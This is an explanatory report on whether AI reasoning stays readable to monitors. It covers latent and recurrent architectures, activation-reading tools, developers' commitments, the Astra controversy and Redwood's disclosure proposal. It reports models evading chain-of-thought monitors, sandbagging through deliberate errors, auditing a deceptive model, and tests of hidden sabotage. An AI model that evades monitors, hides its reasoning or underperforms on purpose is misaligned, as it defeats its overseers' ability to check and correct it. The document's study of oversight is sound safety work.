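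There is also evidence that large models are less opaque than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the estimate in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but says that some of the reaction was overblown. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So these tools don't necessarily fail on larger models, though following a long chain of reasoning requires much more than knowing a neuron's main function.

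Hidden states may be harder to read in models that reason at length without text. Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on DiffusionGemma's design, and that heavy reinforcement learning on final outcomes could make hidden states much more opaque.

The tools also depend on the text they would have to replace. Researchers catch an NLA's false claims about a passage by checking them against the passage, and the first stage of its training uses summaries of written text. A model that reasoned in a thousand latent steps would leave no written record to summarise or check claims against.

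An overseer must also know which states to read. In the audit of the deceptive model, the reward flaws appeared as a known phenomenon in descriptions from NLAs trained just before its middle layer, but not in those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through. Recurrence adds more states to search, since each layer produces a new one on every pass. Reading them all would take a lot of compute, because a single description can be nearly 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 positions per transcript when they looked for suspicion of being tested.

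Anthropic is nevertheless moving in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, its interpretability team says that monitoring hidden states has become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team's examples are GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey calls for improving and evaluating this monitoring as well as deploying it, which suggests the team doesn't consider the tools finished.

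For now, activation reading can supplement the chain of thought but not replace it. Sandbagging would be a good test of whether that is changing, because OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's deliberate errors even with access to its reasoning. A monitor that caught those errors from activations alone, with few false alarms, would outperform the ones that read the text.

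## What developers have promised about readable reasoning

Tools that read hidden states can't yet replace the chain of thought, so oversight depends partly on developers choosing to keep long reasoning in text. No leading developer appears to have publicly promised to do so. Several have accepted the weaker position that they should test how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and count any loss against an architecture when choosing one.

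### The position paper of July 2025

When critics talk about the industry's line on hidden reasoning, they usually mean the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and one of them is Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. None listed an affiliation with xAI or a Chinese developer. They recommend that developers of frontier models do three things:

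1. Develop standard tests of monitorability. These could measure how readable the text is, how much the model can do without writing, whether altering the text changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.
2. Publish the results in system cards, with the methods and their limitations, for as long as the tests have safety value.
3. Consider the scores, along with other evidence about risk, when deciding whether to train or release a model.

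Korbak and colleagues address architecture in their third recommendation. They cite Coconut and Huginn as early examples of latent reasoning, and warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They suggest that a developer "might consider whether to proceed" with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, but they don't ask developers to avoid these designs. If the developer releases such a model, they suggest recording the decision in its system card. They also caution against firm promises to protect the chain of thought in its current form, because training that supervises a model's reasoning might make the model safer.

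The paper doesn't bind any company, though Pachocki's authorship makes its recommendations awkward for OpenAI to ignore. A note on its first page attributes its views to the individual authors and not necessarily to their employers. The paper sets no score at which a developer should stop, and it gives nobody the job of checking. Its two lead authors have also changed jobs since it came out. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, then at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026.

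### The industry body's preference

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) is the closest thing to a joint company position. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief repeats the recommendations on testing and reporting, and advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also says that, all else equal, developers should "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The Forum judged that these methods did not yet do so.

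The condition "all else equal" makes the norm much weaker, because a developer adopts recurrence expecting better or cheaper results, so all else is never equal. The Forum's example is an easy case, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much less legible. The brief doesn't specify how large a gain would justify the loss, and it allows other considerations to override several of its recommendations. A member could adopt a looped model and still claim to have followed the norm, as long as it had treated the lost monitorability as a significant drawback.

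### OpenAI

OpenAI has made the most specific statements, which are firmer about testing than about architecture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests, which the company later released for others to use. It then published a long, mostly unfavorable account of Astra's monitorability in the system card. This is close to what the position paper recommends. Repeated testing was also useful because the Astra results overturned OpenAI's earlier conclusion that controllability was a minor risk.

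OpenAI made its strongest promise in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* pointed out that OpenAI didn't define the limit. How well monitoring works depends heavily on what the monitor can see. Astra often evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning, but seldom evaded those that also saw its actions, except when it deliberately did badly on tests. If the limit applies to monitors that see both, OpenAI may still be far from it. The exception in OpenAI's promise is sensible, since better activation monitors might make up for lost text, but OpenAI would decide whether they did.

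Zvi Mowshowitz noted in November that the decline continued in some tests with GPT-6.2 Astra. No limit has been published, so outsiders can't tell how much closer this brought the company to one.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) called CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how alignment generalises. He said that since its first reasoning models, OpenAI has tried to follow a rule of rewarding outcomes without supervising the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from customers largely to protect it from such supervision. But models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the line between reasoning and supervised output is less clear.

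Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and called for governments or outside auditors to enforce shared safety standards. He made no promise about architecture in the essay or in his earlier comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's, where he set no limit on the depth of later models.

Other OpenAI documents describe monitorability as important without making it a condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving it "a core goal of the research program". In their November study, Pachocki and his co-authors called it a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. They also expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI therefore expects to approach its own limit, which makes the missing definition more important.

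### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has promised more about access than about design. In autumn 2026 it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. But it excluded some categories of information, including "model architectures", because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic has also disclosed in a risk report that it accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought of some Claude models. The position paper encourages this kind of disclosure. Anthropic has no publicly known rule on recurrence or latent reasoning.

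Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, comes closest to tying a safeguard to readable reasoning. It treats automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a reasonable defence against deceptive models, and says that further measures may become necessary once a model can reason effectively in ways people can't monitor. That condition depends on what a model can do, so it would apply with or without loops. The company's researchers have also done much of the practical work, including proposing opaque serial depth and publishing the transparency study of DiffusionGemma. None of this commits Google DeepMind to rejecting a design that fails such a study.

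Meta has weaker ties to the promises. One of its researchers co-wrote the position paper, and the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its researchers created Coconut and helped build HybridAgent, so it has investigated latent reasoning more openly than most developers. It has made no known statement about whether it would use latent reasoning in a frontier model.

### xAI and the Chinese laboratories

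xAI and the leading Chinese laboratories appear to have promised nothing specific about readable reasoning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of company policies on severe risks, lists twelve developers that have published one. xAI is among them, but no Chinese developer is. Such a policy needn't mention chains of thought in any case.

A developer's silence is less worrying if it releases its weights, because anyone can then inspect the model's design. Redwood Research calculated the depth of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without help from the companies that made them. If a Chinese laboratory released an open model with a hundred loops, outsiders could discover the loops within days, but they would not learn about a model that the laboratory kept for its own use.

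### What the European code requires

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the position paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. That is partly right. For models that might pose systemic risks, companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the office a report with a high-level description of the architecture and of how the model differs from their earlier ones. A signatory that added loops to such a model should therefore tell the office.

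But the code doesn't require a depth figure, a loop count or a monitorability score, and it mentions transparent chains of thought only as one example of an emerging safeguard. A developer could use the description "a transformer with recurrent depth" for a model with two loops or one with two hundred. The regulator can ask for more detail, but the public doesn't automatically see the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined, and no leading Chinese laboratory signed. Companies that didn't sign still have duties under the EU's AI Act, including technical documentation of a model's architecture.

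The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that the Act might also make Astra's reduced monitorability a problem for European customers, because it bans some manipulative AI systems and requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Neither rule fits well, since the ban concerns what a system does to people, and a model can log its actions without revealing how it chose them. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability. That is a reason to write new rules, but existing ones don't clearly prohibit hidden reasoning.

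### Whether Astra crossed a line

When The Information first reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry". He said he hoped the report was mistaken. Others had the same worry because of the position paper's warning about designs like Huginn.

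OpenAI replied that critics had misunderstood the design. Pachocki made the comparison with GPT-4, and Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, denied that the company was using neuralese. Carroll warned that competitors might abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had. Some critics then softened their view. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the clarification "great news" but urged companies to go no further until alignment and interpretability tools were much better. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now" but still saw a race to the bottom.

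On the public evidence, OpenAI broke no explicit promise. The position paper's advice on architecture applies to designs without a monitorable chain of thought, and Astra still has one, though it is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum's norm allows a developer to weigh the loss of monitorability against other benefits. Adler's "redline" was a shared understanding among researchers that no company had written down as a rule.

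OpenAI was less open than its own chief scientist had recommended. It reported in its system card how monitorable Astra was, but the public learned about the looping from a leak. Three months later, OpenAI still hadn't explained how it weighed the benefits of looping against the harm to monitoring. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the episode to investors arguing on social media about a company's finances because nobody had audited its accounts.

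OpenAI's staff also disagree about whether developers should promise to keep reasoning readable. Joshua Achiam argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that coordinating the industry around it was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, particularly without a replacement. Shavit's reply is stronger for the next few years, because the best tools for reading activations still produce many false claims. Achiam's argument is a good reason to include in any promise a review date or a test for possible replacements.

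### The dismissals and the October letter

In August 2026, before the public dispute, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted an internal proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

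The two sides give different reasons. In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them:

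- Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denied leaking any.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had kept access from an earlier recruiting task after asking the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

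All three denied being the source of The Information's story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI has said their letter omits a further breach of trust, but it hasn't described the breach, so it's unclear from the public record who is right.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees asks the company to preserve the monitorability of frontier models, support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field, and keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Because they didn't say what the commitment should contain,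 their statement doesn't amount to a promise.

The dismissals matter for compliance, whatever their cause, because employees are the people most likely to notice if a company quietly increases a model's depth. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That fear would weaken any scheme that relies on staff to confirm what a company reports.

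### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies for information rather than calling for a ban. The proposal has three parts.

The first is a regular report on how much hidden reasoning a company's designs allow. It would give the opaque serial depth of the company's typical models and of the deepest model in regular use, preferably as multiples of the depth of a named open model calculated in the same way. For example, a company might report that its most-used model is 1.5 times as deep as Kimi-K3 and its deepest model is 40 times as deep. An outside evaluator would verify the figures without needing to see the architecture, and could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false figures. Companies should also say whether their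 agents exchange hidden states.

The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. This would fill the largest gap in the existing promises, most of which depend on system cards published when a company releases a model. Without it, a developer could rely on a very deep model for its own research for months before outsiders heard of it. Redwood also argues that a company can abandon a design more easily while it is still a prototype.

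Redwood suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, either instead of measuring depth or alongside it. If a new method raises ability without written reasoning much more than past trends would predict from overall ability, it has probably moved reasoning out of the text. This comparison could detect a change like Astra's jump in scores without chain-of-thought.

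In the second part, companies would share what they know about monitorability and let outside experts check it, perhaps every six months and whenever depth rises sharply. The experts would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood sketches tests of increasing strength, which start with asking a model to complete a hidden task without alerting a monitor and go as far as training it to do so. Without that training, a model could look harmless by deliberately doing badly on the weaker tests.

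In the third part, each company would publish a policy on architecture. It would explain which designs it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against readability. It would also indicate roughly how much of its research computing and staff it devotes to such designs.

OpenAI has since done some of what the second part asks. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion "would be detectable". OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable,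 and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The announced terms don't include a depth report or a policy on architecture.

### Trade secrets and enforcement

Redwood accepts that its proposal would expose some intellectual property. The depth figure alone would reveal little, since a competitor couldn't tell from it whether a company uses loops, but a sudden large increase would reveal more. The evidence on monitorability and the figures on research investment are more sensitive because they would show rivals which designs a company thinks are worth pursuing. Achiam similarly says of the reporting on Astra that publicising a leading model's methods helps others catch up.

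Existing access agreements differ in how well they would support verification. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code and model checkpoints when an evaluation needs them, which would be enough to calculate depth. Anthropic doesn't allow staff to share information about architecture with METR. That would block the interviews Redwood has in mind unless the company made an exception for a single number, which would do it little harm.

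Enforcement is harder because the proposal is voluntary and has no penalty for a company that refuses or reports late. The measure is also open to dispute, since different counting methods give different depths for the same model, so Redwood wants companies to publish their method and apply it to open models as well. A company might also argue that a prototype falls just below the capability threshold.

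Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so it may be premature to talk of verifying them. Claims about depth are an exception, because two auditors with the same code and the same rules should get the same answer. Auditors could not check "Our models remain monitorable" in this way, so the second part of Redwood's proposal would have to rely on expert judgement instead.

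### Limits on designs or on results

A commitment could restrict either a model's architecture or what it can do. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposes restricting what models can do. Companies would use a model internally only if it couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had tried hard to get it to succeed. The monitor could use any interpretability technique that the company uses in practice. A developer could then adopt latent reasoning if it could read the hidden states well enough, but would have to stop using even a standard transformer that became too good at evading the monitor.

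One participant in the same discussion replies that this test would come too late. By the time a company can run it, it has paid for the training and wants to use the model, so staff who doubt the results would have to overcome strong commercial pressure. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. The harm from a new architecture might also build up slowly. Suppose no-CoT time horizons start at 3 minutes and double every year, and a recurrent design shortens the doubling time to eight months. After a year the horizons would be 6 and about 8.5 minutes, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates for Astra. After three years they would be 24 and 68 minutes, and the company might have built everything around the new design.

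Hubinger answers that a design is easier to remove once there is evidence that it does harm. That may be true of small changes, but the reply is more convincing about expensive ones. However, if OpenAI is right that most of Astra's decline came from greater capability and from training, an architectural rule banning deep recurrence would have prevented little of it. The two kinds of rule cover different failures, and the reply suggests using both.

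### Three designs and the promises they would test

Three hypothetical changes to a model with 60 layers and an opaque serial depth of 5,160 illustrate how much the existing promises would constrain a developer. In the first, the model runs all its layers twice per token, which doubles the depth to 10,320, and still writes out its reasoning. In the second, the layers are split into a fast and a slow module of 30 each, and the model runs eight cycles per token, each with seven fast updates and one slow update. That makes 64 module updates per token, or 1,920 layers, and a depth of about 165,000. In the third, the model takes 10,000 latent steps and writes only its answer, for a depth of about 52 million.

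| Promise | Two loops | Many hierarchical cycles | Latent thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test monitorability and publish the results (position paper) | Kept if published | Kept if published | Kept if published |
| Prefer designs that need written reasoning (Frontier Model Forum) | Kept | Strained | Broken, unless interpretability has caught up |
| Accept no loss of monitoring beyond a limit (OpenAI) | Probably kept | Strained | Broken without a proven substitute |
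| Don't supervise the reasoning (OpenAI) | Kept | Depends on the training | Kept in form only |
| Describe the architecture to the AI Office (EU code) | Kept if described | Kept if described | Kept if described |

The model with two loops still needs text for any long calculation, so it satisfies the Forum's preference. It would strain OpenAI's limit only if tests showed a clear further decline in monitoring. The main risk is that the developer treats each small increase as acceptable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 didn't worry him much, but that a gradual slide to a large number of loops would be very bad. None of the promises in the table specifies where such a slide must stop.

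The hierarchical model is the hardest to judge. It would still write out its longest reasoning, but it could do 32 times as much serial computation before each token. If Joey Yudelson's rough estimate held over such a range, the model's ability to evade monitors would rise three- to fourfold. The developer could truthfully say that the model needs a chain of thought for serial reasoning, even if the model could now do, between tokens, much of the planning that monitors are meant to detect. OpenAI's rule against supervising reasoning would also need interpretation, because training like HRM's directly supervises the intermediate answers, while training like HRM-Text's does not.

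A model that thinks in latent space and produces text only at the end would conflict with the purpose of every promise about monitorability, but with the wording of only some. Its developer could follow the position paper's advice by running the recommended tests, publishing terrible scores and explaining its decision in the system card. It could follow OpenAI's rule by leaving the latent reasoning unsupervised, although nobody could read the reasoning that the rule was meant to protect. OpenAI also monitors the chains of thought of models that it uses internally, and with this model those monitors would have access only to actions and answers. To stay within its promised limit, the company would need evidence that activation monitors, or something else, could replace chain-of-thought monitoring. If xAI or a Chinese laboratory built the same model, it would break no known promise about readable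 reasoning.
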